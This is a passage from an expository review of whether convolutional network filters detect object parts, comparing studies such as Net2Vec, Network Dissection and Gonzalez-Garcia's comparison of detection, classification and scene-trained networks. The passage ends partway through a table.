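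The clusters outperformed single filters even though there were fewer to choose from, with 176 for cars after merging compared with 512 filters in the layer. However, the clusters had the advantage of being specific to cars, while the filters were shared across 1,000 categories. The clusters also needed the rescaling to beat single filters. On the annotated points of cars, 512 clusters scored 48 with rescaling and 35 without it, while single filters scored 38. This suggests that a part is represented more by the relative strengths of many responses than by their overall strength.

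Even the clusters missed much of the information in the layer. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the same responses, using the annotated points as labels, and it scored 58 for cars, compared with 45 for the merged clusters. All these scores come from a lenient test, which counted a detection as correct if it was within 56 pixels of the target, in images whose shorter side was only 224 pixels.

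Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned the mixtures directly. For each Broden concept they trained one weight per filter and predicted the concept wherever the weighted sum was high enough:

prediction = σ(Σ_k w_k · s_k)

Here s_k is 1 where filter k's response is among its strongest 0.5% and 0 elsewhere, w_k is the learned weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A prediction above 0.5 counts as "present". Unlike the genetic algorithm's pools, these mixtures can have negative weights, so a strong response from one filter can lower the prediction for the part.

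On images held out from training, the mixture of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in layer 5 of an ImageNet AlexNet. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of filters, performance on parts peaked at about eight filters and then declined. They attribute the decline to unstable training, so eight is not necessarily the number a part needs. Still, a typical part seems to involve a small group of filters rather than a single filter or the whole layer.

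These results are compatible with the rotation test. A single filter is a much better part detector than a random mixture, but a learned mixture is usually better still. Fong and Vedaldi also found that the filters with the highest IoU for a concept tended to get the largest weights, so the single-filter view is incomplete rather than wrong.

A single filter can also respond to several parts. One layer-5 filter that Fong and Vedaldi examined responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) found a more extreme case in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each of 15 annotated bird parts, they searched the 256 filters of an ImageNet network for the one whose activity was, on average, nearest to that part. Five filters covered all 15 parts, and one of them was the best match for the beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat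 and breast.

With these filters, Simon and colleagues located parts with an average error of 17% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, without being given the box. That is usefully precise for a network that never trained on part labels. But a filter that gives the same output for the beak and the eyes can't distinguish them, and mostly locates the region around the head. If the network distinguishes beaks from eyes, it must use other filters or differences between several filters. The study is therefore weak evidence that each part has its own filter, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of part detectors. It also doesn't directly test whether groups of filters represent parts.

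A learned mixture of filters may detect a part by detecting the object that the part belongs to. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The weights for "wheel" and "bicycle" had a cosine of 0.86, so the mixture for wheels may work largely by recognizing bicycles. The mixture is also a probe, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information.

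The most direct evidence about tasks comes from Fong and Vedaldi, who compared networks trained with human labels to self-supervised AlexNets, which were trained on puzzles made from the images or videos themselves. Using a learned mixture of filters instead of the best single filter improved scores by a factor of five to six for the self-supervised networks and two to four for the networks trained with labels. The gap between the two kinds of network is therefore smaller for mixtures than for single filters. The comparison covers all concepts, not only parts, but it suggests that the training task can affect how concepts are arranged among filters as well as how much the network learns.

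### How selective a detector has to be

Gale and colleagues object to the word "detector". They found no unit in any AlexNet layer they tested that came close to separating one class from the rest. The best unit responded more strongly to 8% of the images of its preferred class than to any image of another class. In two other networks, they looked at three units that Network Dissection ranked highest for "bus". These units responded more strongly to buses on average, but their strongest responses were not mainly to buses. Gale and colleagues conclude that image classification networks "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

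The false-alarm rates above 96% that Gale and colleagues report are partly due to how rare each class is. Monarch butterflies, for example, made up only 1,241 of 721,536 test images. A unit that responded to 90% of them and to 5% of all other images would respond to about 1,100 Monarchs and 36,000 other images, so about 97% of its responses would be false alarms. Most people would still consider that unit informative about Monarchs. The reported rates are therefore less damning than they seem, although they do show that one unit could not identify the class alone.

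The test is also poorly suited to parts, because many classes share them. A perfect wheel detector would respond to bicycles, buses, tractors and prams. If it were scored against any one of these classes, its many responses to the others would count as false alarms, and it would look like a poor detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that their most selective units respond to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others. Such a feature could be a part, or a pattern on a butterfly's wing.

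Nobody seems to have answered Gale and colleagues directly. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) is the closest thing to a reply, but it came out two years earlier and responded to a different criticism, that selective units matter no more to a network's overall accuracy than other units do. It measured accuracy on individual classes instead, and found that silencing highly selective units damaged recognition of specific classes. This damage can be hard to see in overall accuracy, because a unit that matters for one class in 1,000 barely affects the average. Gale and colleagues accept that silencing has this effect, but don't think it makes the units detectors.

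I think the two sides disagree less about the facts than about how reliable something must be to count as a detector. Whether a network needs selective units at all matters more for the task-demand hypothesis. Silencing units in a trained network can't settle this, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, because it shows only what that network has come to rely on. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that discouraged class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that it can sometimes make them worse. If the same is true of parts, a task could require knowledge of wheels without requiring any single unit to be selective for them.

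### Subspaces and sparse features in newer models

In October 2026, Saha, Bergen and Khosla extended the rotation idea into a general test in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They asked whether two kinds of information occupy separate sets of units, separate directions after a rotation, or separate directions after any reversible linear mapping that distorts the space by no more than a set amount. Each option is less strict than the one before. Separation after a rotation would mean that a network keeps the two kinds of information apart even though every unit responds to both.

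The experiments on vision models compared three ways of separating a picture's content from its artistic style. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, sorting the units into a content set and a style set barely separated the two. An image's nearest neighbours in the style set shared its style only 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content set. The ratio was 7.2 with a learned rotation and 16.1 with a general linear mapping. Most of the other architectures showed the same pattern, but in ResNets style was hard to retrieve with any of the three methods.

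Content and style are much broader than wheels and heads, so this is indirect evidence about parts. It also shows only that the information is separable, because Saha and colleagues measured retrieval in the vision models and did not silence anything. They did use silencing in small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks, and scored how selectively it harmed one task and spared the other. In networks whose units squash their responses between −1 and 1, the score was 0.00 for sets of units and 0.37 after a rotation. In networks whose units suppress negative values, sets of units already scored 0.59. AlexNet's filters also suppress negative values, which may be one reason so many of them correspond to nameable concepts.

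Saha and colleagues have to specify in advance what they want to separate. A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions without such instructions. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c), x̂ = W₂f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the values in f)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W₁, W₂, b and c are learned. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activity and can involve many units, so the method can find a part that no single unit represents.

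In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on DINOv3's responses to photographs of fish. They tested it on other photographs in which people had outlined ten body parts, and picked the best feature for each part. The mean AP was 54.3, and seven of the ten parts had a feature with an AP of at least 30. These scores are for small image patches, so they aren't comparable with AP for boxes. Parts that covered more patches had better features, much as large parts did better in AlexNet. Beattie and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of decomposing the activity, but not with DINOv3's own units, so we don't know how much the dictionary improved on single units for fish parts.

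They also found a large difference between models on ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with labels mainly for whole objects and surfaces. Features from DINOv3 reached a mean AP of 38.9, while those from Perception Encoder, a model trained on images with text, reached 11.0. Yet the autoencoder reconstructed Perception Encoder's activity more accurately, with twice as many features active at a time. Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training produces activity that is easier to split into sparse features. If so, a lower score for single features does not necessarily mean that the model has learned less.

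Results from *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging for sparse autoencoders. The paper tested three of them on DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, using images with outlined parts. It described each part by the features active inside it, then checked whether the most similar region in any other image was the same part. The match was correct 58%, 49% and 41% of the time for the three autoencoders, and 80% of the time for the paper's own method, which assigns every location to exactly one of 1,024 learned prototypes. Like the clusters of 2015, a prototype describes a whole pattern of activity instead of a single direction in it.

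Pardyl and colleagues ran the autoencoders as baselines for a rival method and allowed each only 16 features per image, which may have limited their performance. There are also few independent tests to compare with, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes a shortage of realistic images with known concepts for evaluating sparse autoencoders on vision models. The assumption that a concept is a direction may also be wrong. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of features in DINO models, proposes that concepts are regions of activation space, which prototypes would represent better than directions would.

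All four methods in the DisParQ comparison use the same frozen model, although DisParQ also combines several of the model's layers. Their scores still ranged from 41% to 80%. This gap is larger than many of the differences between networks that researchers attribute to the training task.

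## Part scores after training for detection, image classification and scene classification

In their 2016 comparison of tasks, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored six networks with the same measure, the mAP of the best filter combinations for 105 parts, on the same object crops. Four of the networks are AlexNets. The other two are VGG16 networks, which have 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, and the researchers scored these at the last layer of blocks 3, 4 and 5.

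| Network | Pre-training | Training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, detection | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC 2012 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, classification | none | ImageNet | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scenes | none | Places | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, detection from scratch | none | PASCAL VOC 2012 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG16, detection | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC 2012 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
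| VGG16, classification | none | ImageNet | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

In layer 5, the detection network scored highest, followed by the classification network and then the scene network, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had expected. They took the classification network's score of 23.2 as a sign that parts help with naming objects too, and the detection network's higher score as a sign that parts matter more for detection. The scene network's scores are low and hardly rise with depth, which suggested to them that parts play a smaller role in recognizing places. This pattern is the basis of the task-demand hypothesis.

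The expected order holds only in layer 5. In layers 3 and 4, the classification network scores 0.9 and 0.4 points higher than the detection network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues argue that the task should matter most in the higher layers, near the final classifier that uses their responses. That is plausible, but among the AlexNets, the only evidence for detection over classification is then a 1.0-point difference in layer 5.

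### The detection network's one-point lead

Luck in the search for filter combinations probably doesn't explain the difference. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the search for car wheels ten times with different random seeds, the AP had a standard deviation of only 0.03. Luck in training the networks is harder to rule out, because each row of the table seems to describe a single trained network, and a second network trained the same way would get a somewhat different score.

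If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, for example, the difference between two networks, each trained once, would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. A lead of 1.0 would then not be unusual, but the scene network's deficit of five or six points would be far too large to be due to chance. The lead is also an average over 105 parts, so it could come from a gain of 21 points on just five of them.

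The detection network also had an advantage in the test because it was the only one of the three trained on the test photographs and on objects cropped in the same way. That might well give it a one-point lead even if detection required parts no more than classification does.

There is a good reason why detection training should have changed layer 5 so little. After ImageNet pre-training, further training on boxes mostly affects the layers after the convolutional ones. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, compared an AlexNet before and after this kind of fine-tuning. For each unit, they took all responses above a threshold and measured how evenly these were spread over the 20 object classes:

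H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of the total response that came from objects of class c. H is zero for a unit that responds to only one class and rises as the responses spread over more classes. Agrawal and colleagues combined H across all thresholds into one score per unit. Among the most selective tenth of units in each layer, fine-tuning lowered this score by about 1% in layer 3, left it almost unchanged in layer 4, and lowered it by 6% in layer 5. It lowered the score by 10% and 21% in the two fully connected layers that follow.

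Detection accuracy followed a similar pattern. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, fine-tuning raised the mAP of a detector built on layer-5 features from 44.2 to 47.3, and of one built on the last hidden layer from 44.7 to 54.2. Agrawal and colleagues got an mAP of 53.3 when they fine-tuned only the fully connected layers and 54.1 when they fine-tuned the entire network. With about three times as many boxes, the gap grew, with mAPs of 56.0 and 59.2.

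An AlexNet can therefore become a good detector while its layer-5 filters change little from classification training. Detection may still make more use of parts than classification does. During fine-tuning, R-CNN counts a proposed region as a bicycle only if its IoU with an annotated bicycle is at least 0.5, so a region that shows just one wheel usually counts as background. A wheel filter responds to both kinds of region, so to distinguish them the network needs to take into account where in the region the wheels are.

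Agrawal and colleagues tested how much position matters by replacing each filter's final 6 by 6 grid of layer-5 responses with the grid's highest value, which keeps the strength of the response but discards its position. Detection mAP fell from 47.6 to 25.4, while image classification mAP fell only from 65.6 to 62.5.

Both tasks can thus use the same wheel filter, but detection also requires later layers to use the positions in that filter's feature map. If this is right, detection may need parts more than classification does without producing more part detectors in layer 5. Part scores for individual layers would mostly not show this difference, because the fully connected layers would learn how the parts are arranged.

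Fine-tuning may also concentrate information in fewer filters, which would raise AP without adding new information. Agrawal and colleagues ranked the layer-5 filters by how useful they were for recognizing each class and counted how many filters it took to reach 90% of the full performance. After fine-tuning, the number fell from 100 to 50 for cows, from 45 to 30 for horses and from 15 to 10 for people, but rose from 30 to 35 for dogs. These counts concern whole objects, but a similar shift for parts could account for some of the one-point lead.

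### Classification compared with scenes

The comparison between the classification and scene networks is a better test of the hypothesis, because both started from random weights, learned from more than a million photographs and never trained on object boxes. The classification network scores 2.5 points higher in layer 3, 3.9 in layer 4 and 5.1 in layer 5. It had about half as many training images, so a larger training set can't explain its lead.

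The gap also widens with depth, as one would expect if the task were responsible. Both tasks need the edges and textures that early layers detect, but their demands on later layers should differ more. From layer 3 to layer 5, the classification network's score rises by 3.2 points and the scene network's by 0.6.

However, the crops suit the classification network better, because they centre on one object, as most ImageNet photographs do. A filter in the scene network might respond reliably to the small wheels of bicycles in a street but not to a wheel that takes up a third of the picture. That filter would get a low AP score even though it detects wheels well in the kind of photograph the network was trained on. Some of the 5.1 points may therefore be due to the photographs rather than the task.

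### Detection without pre-training

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also trained an AlexNet for detection starting from random weights, and kept the rest of the training the same. Its layer 5 score was 18.2, 6.0 points below the pre-trained detection network's score and almost the same as the scene network's 18.1. In layers 3 and 4 it had the lowest scores of the four AlexNets. It was trained for the same task as the pre-trained detection network and had the same two advantages in the test.

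Detection training alone does not guarantee a high part score. The detection network's first place in the original ranking depends on its pre-training on classification, which raised its score by 6.0 points, about the same as its 6.1-point lead over the scene network. Among the AlexNets that started from random weights, the classification network scored highest in layer 5 at 23.2, followed by the detection and scene networks at about 18.

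Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the low score to the small size of PASCAL VOC. The results of Agrawal and colleagues support this to some extent. They trained AlexNet detectors with and without ImageNet pre-training on two sets of boxes, and obtained these mAP values for detecting whole objects:

| Boxes in the training set | From scratch | Pre-trained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
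| About 37,000 | 52.3 | 59.2 |

A network trained from scratch on few boxes is a much worse object detector, so it isn't surprising that its filters are also worse at detecting parts. A defender of the task-demand hypothesis can say that the network needed parts but had too little data to learn them. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis, because predicting how well a network detects parts would then require knowing its training data and starting weights as well as its task.

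One could test the defence by scoring the parts in a scratch network trained on the larger set, but neither paper does this. That network detects objects almost as well as the pre-trained network with 13,000 boxes. If its part score also came close to 24, a shortage of boxes would explain the 2016 result. If the score stayed near 18, ImageNet's photographs and 1,000 categories would seem to be a better source of part detectors than boxes.

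The pre-trained network's greater total amount of training probably matters little. Agrawal and colleagues tested a classification network at different stages of its ImageNet training and found that more training of the same kind eventually almost stopped improving its layer-5 features. The features' mAP for naming objects in PASCAL photographs rose from 33.0 after 5,000 steps to 65.5 after 205,000, but only to 65.6 after 305,000.

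### A larger difference in VGG16

The results for VGG16 fit the hypothesis better. The detection network scores higher than the classification network in all three layers, by 0.5, 1.9 and 4.0 points. The gap in the last layer is four times as large as in AlexNet.

The reason may be that detection training changes VGG16's convolutional layers more than AlexNet's. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) reports that freezing all 13 convolutional layers lowered VGG16's detection mAP from 66.9 to 61.4. This 5.5-point loss is larger than the 0.8- and 3.2-point losses that Agrawal and colleagues found for AlexNet. If VGG16's filters have to adapt more to detection, the task could have a greater effect on what they respond to.

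But filters that adapt more to the task can also adapt more to the training photographs. The part test uses those same photographs, so some of the four points may come from filters fitting the particular bicycles and cats in them. We would need scores on new photographs to know how much.

After detection training, VGG16's last layer had better part detectors than AlexNet's, scoring 26.1 compared with 24.2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reasoned that if VGG16's greater depth were the cause, VGG16 should also score higher after classification training. It scored 22.1, slightly below AlexNet's 23.2, so they concluded that the detection network's better performance was responsible.

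For detection, the network that performs better also has the higher part score. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, VGG16 reached a detection mAP of 62.2, compared with 54.2 for AlexNet. VGG16 is also considerably better than AlexNet at classifying ImageNet photographs, but its part score after training for that task is lower than AlexNet's. Better performance therefore can't fully explain higher part scores, and a network can become much better at classifying objects without its filters becoming better part detectors.

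The VGG16 scores also show why comparing different designs layer by layer is misleading. VGG16 scores only 12 to 13 in block 3, while the detection and classification AlexNets score 19 to 20 in layer 3. But VGG16 has six more convolutional layers after block 3, and AlexNet has only two after layer 3, so VGG16 can form its part detectors later.

### Detectors that respond to whole objects

Three years later, *An Analysis of Pre-Training on Object Detection* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studied larger networks and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It found that detection networks tend to respond over the entire object, while classification networks focus on its most distinctive parts. The study compared two versions of ResNet-101, a convolutional network with about 100 layers. Both were trained on ImageNet classification, and one was then trained as a detector on OpenImages,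 a collection of 1.74 million photographs with 14.6 million labelled boxes in 500 classes.

Li and colleagues averaged the 2,048 feature maps of each network's last convolutional block and displayed the average as a heat map over the photograph to show where the network responds. In their examples, the classification network's map was strongest on a distinctive part of the object, while the detection network's covered the whole object. When a photograph contained several objects, the detection network's map also separated them more clearly.

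Next, they looked at which regions each network relied on. They replaced the output layers of both networks with a linear classifier for Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 257 categories. They then moved a blank square of 60 by 60 pixels across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. When the square covered the head of a dog or a camel, the probability dropped to zero for the classification network but not for the detection network. The heat maps and masking results are illustrative examples, not averages over a whole dataset.

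In a third comparison, Li and colleagues froze both networks, averaged each feature map of the last block over all positions, and trained a linear probe on the averages. On Caltech-256, the probe identified the correct category in 84.7% of photographs with the classification network's features and in 76.7% with the detection network's. Accuracy was also higher with the classification network's features on a set of scenes (57.3% against 51.1%) and a set of flowers (87.4% against 83.1%).

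The use of OpenImages as training data probably doesn't explain the detection network's lower accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another detector on ImageNet photographs with boxes, and the probe reached the same accuracy on Caltech-256 as it did with the OpenImages detector. So detection training seems to make categories harder for a linear probe to identify, at least when the probe gets no information about position. These accuracies don't directly measure how well the networks represent parts, because the probe only had to predict the category.

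Both detectors were first trained on ImageNet classification, so their lower accuracy means that detection training either removed some of the information a linear probe could use or changed it into a form the probe could use less well. But in the 2016 comparison, training on boxes slightly raised the part score.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because averaging the filters' maps can hide part detectors. Suppose a detection network has four filters, one each for a dog's head, torso, legs and tail. The average of their maps covers the entire dog. If a classification network has a head filter and three filters that don't respond to dogs at all, its average peaks on the head. Judging by the averages, only the classification network seems to respond to parts, although it has one part detector and the detection network has four.

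An average that covers the entire dog could equally come from four filters that each respond over all of it. The averaged maps can't distinguish these cases, but the AP test can, because it scores filters one at a time or in small groups. A network could also have excellent detectors for the 105 annotated parts and still have an averaged map dominated by filters that respond to something else.

The masking result is ambiguous for a similar reason. If a network detects a dog's legs and tail as well as its head, it can still recognize the dog when the head is hidden. A small drop in probability may therefore mean either that the network doesn't represent the head or that it can rely on other parts. Li and colleagues favour the interpretation that the detector relies on the object's full extent, and the masking result fits this interpretation even if the network has part detectors.

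The difference in training task may matter more, since "detection" refers to two different tasks here. The 2016 detection network was trained only to classify the contents of ready-made boxes. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, a separate linear model adjusted the boxes afterwards, and fitting that model did not change the network. The later detectors were also trained to predict the position and size of each box, and errors in those predictions changed the network's weights.

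To predict a box around a dog, a network has to locate the tip of the nose and the end of the tail. Features that respond over the whole animal help with this, even on patches of fur that are little use for identifying the breed or species. Classifying the contents of a box that has already been drawn doesn't require such features. The 2016 detection network's task was close to this kind of classification, and the network behaved like a classifier when Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out parts of the image. Its score depended heavily on the wheels for bicycles and on the head for cats.

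Other results from Li and colleagues support this explanation. When they fine-tuned both networks for detection on PASCAL VOC, the one already trained on OpenImages boxes had an mAP 2.2 points higher at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, its lead was 4.8 points, so the earlier training on boxes had helped most with placing them precisely.

They also found that the detection network's features depend more on an object's size and shape. The pairs of photographs it represents most similarly tend to show objects of similar size and shape. Objects with a similar texture but different sizes can be close together in the classification network's feature space and far apart in the detection network's. The 2016 test could not have revealed this difference, because warping the crops makes every object roughly the same size.

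This sensitivity to size and position may explain some of the lower probe accuracy. Li and colleagues also trained probes on a later layer of the detector, where accuracy on Caltech-256 was 69.7% with the full 14 by 14 grid of responses and 74.1% after averaging over all positions. They acknowledge that a probe with more inputs can also overfit more easily. Even so, the result suggests that this sensitivity, which helps a detector place boxes, can make objects harder to identify.

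Between the two studies, the task changed from classifying boxes to finding them, and the features changed in a way that suits the new task. This fits the task-demand hypothesis. However, the original ranking put detection first because it should need parts most, and a detector that responds over whole objects may need them less than a classifier does. If the hypothesis can explain either result after the fact, the contrast between the studies does not support it. Testing it would require measuring how much each task needs parts before scoring the filters.

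### Later comparisons that measure parts

Li and colleagues used no part labels. The nearest later comparison that did is Schwalbe's *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021). It covers AlexNet and VGG16, both trained for ImageNet classification, and Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

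Schwalbe used a modified version of Net2Vec to train a linear probe for each of five body parts: legs, arms, hands, feet and eyes. COCO gives the positions of joints and eyes but not the outlines of body parts, so Schwalbe drew thick lines along the arms and legs and dots at the wrists, ankles and eyes. Schwalbe then scored each probe by the IoU between its predictions and these lines and dots over the whole test set.

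Mask R-CNN scored clearly higher than the two classification networks, which did especially badly on hands and feet. This agrees with the 2016 ranking, but the networks differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about the effect of the task. Mask R-CNN is much larger, and Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require a larger network. It also received images of 400 by 400 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 for the others, and a coarse grid of responses makes a good IoU hard to reach on small parts. Finally, it was trained on COCO photographs with "person" as a class, while ImageNet's 1,000 categories include hardly any people.

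In the same experiments, Schwalbe trained separate probes on people who appeared small, medium or large in the photograph, and compared their weights with those of a probe trained on all sizes. In the layers with the best scores, the cosine between the two sets of weights was over 0.7, so the networks seem to represent a leg in much the same way whether the person is near or far. These networks include the AlexNet and the VGG16, which had trained without boxes. A network apparently doesn't need boxes to learn a body part across different sizes, which may weaken the argument that boxes help because they show every object at a similar size.

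The scores also depend on how one trains the probe. With the original Net2Vec settings, the average IoU for parts was below 0.05, which a probe can reach by marking every pixel as the part. Schwalbe obtained much better results from the same kind of linear probe by changing the loss function, optimizer, batch size and learning rate. A low score for parts may therefore be due to a badly trained probe rather than to the network.

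Another way to compare tasks is to measure how well training for one prepares a network for another. *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (2021), by Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, including Ferrari, who also co-wrote the 2016 study, reports over 2,000 such experiments. The tasks included object detection and keypoint detection, in which a network locates the joints and other body parts of people or dogs. Each network trained first on ImageNet classification, then on a source task and finally on a target task.

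Mensink and colleagues found that training on a different type of task could help, but whether it did depended heavily on which two tasks they combined. The kind of photograph mattered more than the type of task, and starting from ImageNet weights always gave better results than starting from random ones. They measured final performance on each task and did not look for part detectors. But their results agree with the 2016 table that a network's earlier training can matter as much as its current task.

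No later study seems to have repeated the 2016 part-score measurements on detectors that predict their own boxes. This could now be done without pre-training because, as Li and colleagues point out, detectors trained from random weights on a large dataset such as COCO can match pre-trained ones if they train for long enough. The part scores of such a detector would show whether the 2016 network trained from scratch scored only 18.2 because it had too few boxes.

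## What networks trained on scenes learn instead of parts

The scene network in the 2016 comparison scored only 18.1 for parts in layer 5, although it was trained on more photographs than any of the other networks. Two years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had found that many units in a scene network of the same design detect whole objects, such as beds, lamps and buildings. They had trained that network with no object labels, only the names of places.

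### People's labels for the units of two networks

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues compared two AlexNets with identical layers, both trained from random weights. The one trained on ImageNet reached 57.4% accuracy, and the one trained on Places reached 50.0%.

Zhou and colleagues collected the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, from a set of 200,000 that was about half objects and half scenes. They then cut out the regions responsible, using the receptive fields they had measured with small moving patches. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the top 60 regions for a unit and described what the regions had in common. The workers also marked any regions that didn't fit and sorted the description into one of six groups: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, surfaces, object parts, objects,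 or scenes. The researchers kept a label only if more than 75% of the regions fitted it, which was true of about 60% of the units in each layer.

The object-trained network had more part units, especially around layer 4, and more units for simple elements and colours. The scene-trained network had more units for objects and scenes. These labels describe only a unit's strongest responses, but the workers labelled both networks the same way, so the difference between the networks is more trustworthy than either set of labels alone.

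The two networks also differ more in deeper layers. Zhou and colleagues picked the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each layer as a whole. For the second layer, 55% of the photographs picked for the object-trained network came from ImageNet, compared with 47% for the scene-trained one. For the last hidden layer, the figures were 78% and 24%.

### Objects as the components of a scene

A bedroom consists of a bed, a lamp and walls, much as a dog consists of a head, legs and a tail. If a network learns the components of what it is trained to name, training on objects should produce part detectors and training on scenes should produce object detectors. A scene network's low part score would then support the task-demand hypothesis.

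The analogy between the objects in a scene and the parts of an object is imperfect. Zhou and colleagues point out that an object's parts keep a fairly fixed arrangement, while the objects in a scene can stand almost anywhere. A unit that responds to an entire face will miss few faces, but one that responds only to a bed with a lamp on its left will miss many bedrooms. Separate detectors for each component may therefore be more useful for scenes than for objects.

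Removing objects from photographs one by one showed that the scene network relies on objects. The reduced images kept the bed in 87% of bedrooms, the bookcase in 96% of bookstores, paintings in 81% of art galleries and the carousel in 75% of amusement parks.

This version of the test used outlines that people had drawn around objects, so it could only remove or keep whole objects and could not have shown that a headboard alone was enough. But Zhou and colleagues also ran a version that divided the photographs into regions automatically, without object outlines, and the reduced bedrooms still usually contained the region of the bed.

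The best test is to look at which objects get detectors. In layer 5, the scene network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, but one or none for many other objects. Zhou and colleagues considered that the network might learn either the objects that appear most often or the ones that best distinguish one kind of scene from another.

To compare an object's usefulness for recognizing scenes with how often it appears, the researchers used 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, which covers the same 205 kinds of scene and has outlines for every object. They found the most informative object for recognizing each kind of scene, then counted how many kinds of scene each object came first for. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object, while how often the object appeared had a correlation of only 0.54 with the number of units.

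This is the right kind of evidence for the selection claim because Zhou and colleagues measured usefulness from the annotations, not from the network. Informativeness accounts for about 71% of the variation in unit counts and frequency for about 29%. The two overlap, since a common object has more chances to be informative. Zhou and colleagues don't report the correlation between them, but if it were about 0.64, frequency would have no connection with unit counts beyond its link to informativeness (0.84 × 0.64 = 0.54).

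A few objects with many units, such as buildings, can dominate a correlation like this. Size could also contribute, because large objects are probably easier for a unit to detect and more useful for recognizing a scene. The test covers only objects in one network, so it supports the selection claim for the components of scenes but doesn't show whether the same rule holds for the parts of objects.

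### How many units detect objects

The published counts for the scene network differ slightly. Zhou and colleagues report in their paper that 115 of the 256 units in layer 5 do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. Their slides on the same work list 151, along with 59 for the ImageNet network, and give no reason for the change. In the extended Network Dissection study, Zhou and colleagues had new raters check the earlier descriptions, and the raters confirmed 114 object units. All three counts are about twice the ImageNet network's 59 or more, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

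Network Dissection, which matches units to outlined concepts automatically, shows a smaller difference. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, used it to count object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks:

| Network | Training set | Object units | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
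| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Scene training gives the AlexNet more object units and a wider range of objects than object training does. In the much deeper ResNet, scene training still gives the wider range, but object training gives more units. Dog detectors are the most common kind in both ImageNet networks. In the 2014 study, workers also found 15 dog units in layer 5 of the ImageNet AlexNet, and several for dogs' bodies and legs.

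A network trained on objects evidently learns detectors for whole dogs as well as for their parts, and the ResNet has hundreds of units for whole objects. Several dog detectors are probably useful for telling apart ImageNet's many categories of dog. But if object-trained networks learned the parts of objects just as scene-trained networks learn the objects in scenes, they should learn mainly the parts of dogs. The two kinds of training therefore differ at most in the proportion of part detectors to object detectors they produce.

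Even for AlexNet, the number of object units seems to depend on which scene photographs the network learned from. The scene AlexNet in the table learned from a version of Places with 365 categories, according to Zhou's slides on Network Dissection, while the 2016 comparison of part scores used the older version with 205. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the label of every layer-5 unit in an AlexNet trained on the older version. Only 51 of these units are object detectors, compared with 49 in the ImageNet network, although they cover 31 different objects rather than 21.

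The list and the table may come from different versions of the procedure, so small differences between them mean little. Luck in training is a less likely explanation, because the number of detectors stayed about the same when Zhou and colleagues trained the 205-category network three more times from different random weights. The safest conclusion is that scene training leads to detectors for a greater variety of objects, while its advantage in the total number of object units is less reliable.

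### Part units in the scene AlexNet

Part units are rare in the AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, according to both people's labels and Network Dissection. The table shows how many units of each type the network has. The first three columns count the descriptions that raters confirmed in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and the last column tallies the list from MIT CSAIL.

| Type of concept | People, layer 3 | People, layer 4 | People, layer 5 | Network Dissection, layer 5 |
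|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 109 | 127 | 114 | 51 |
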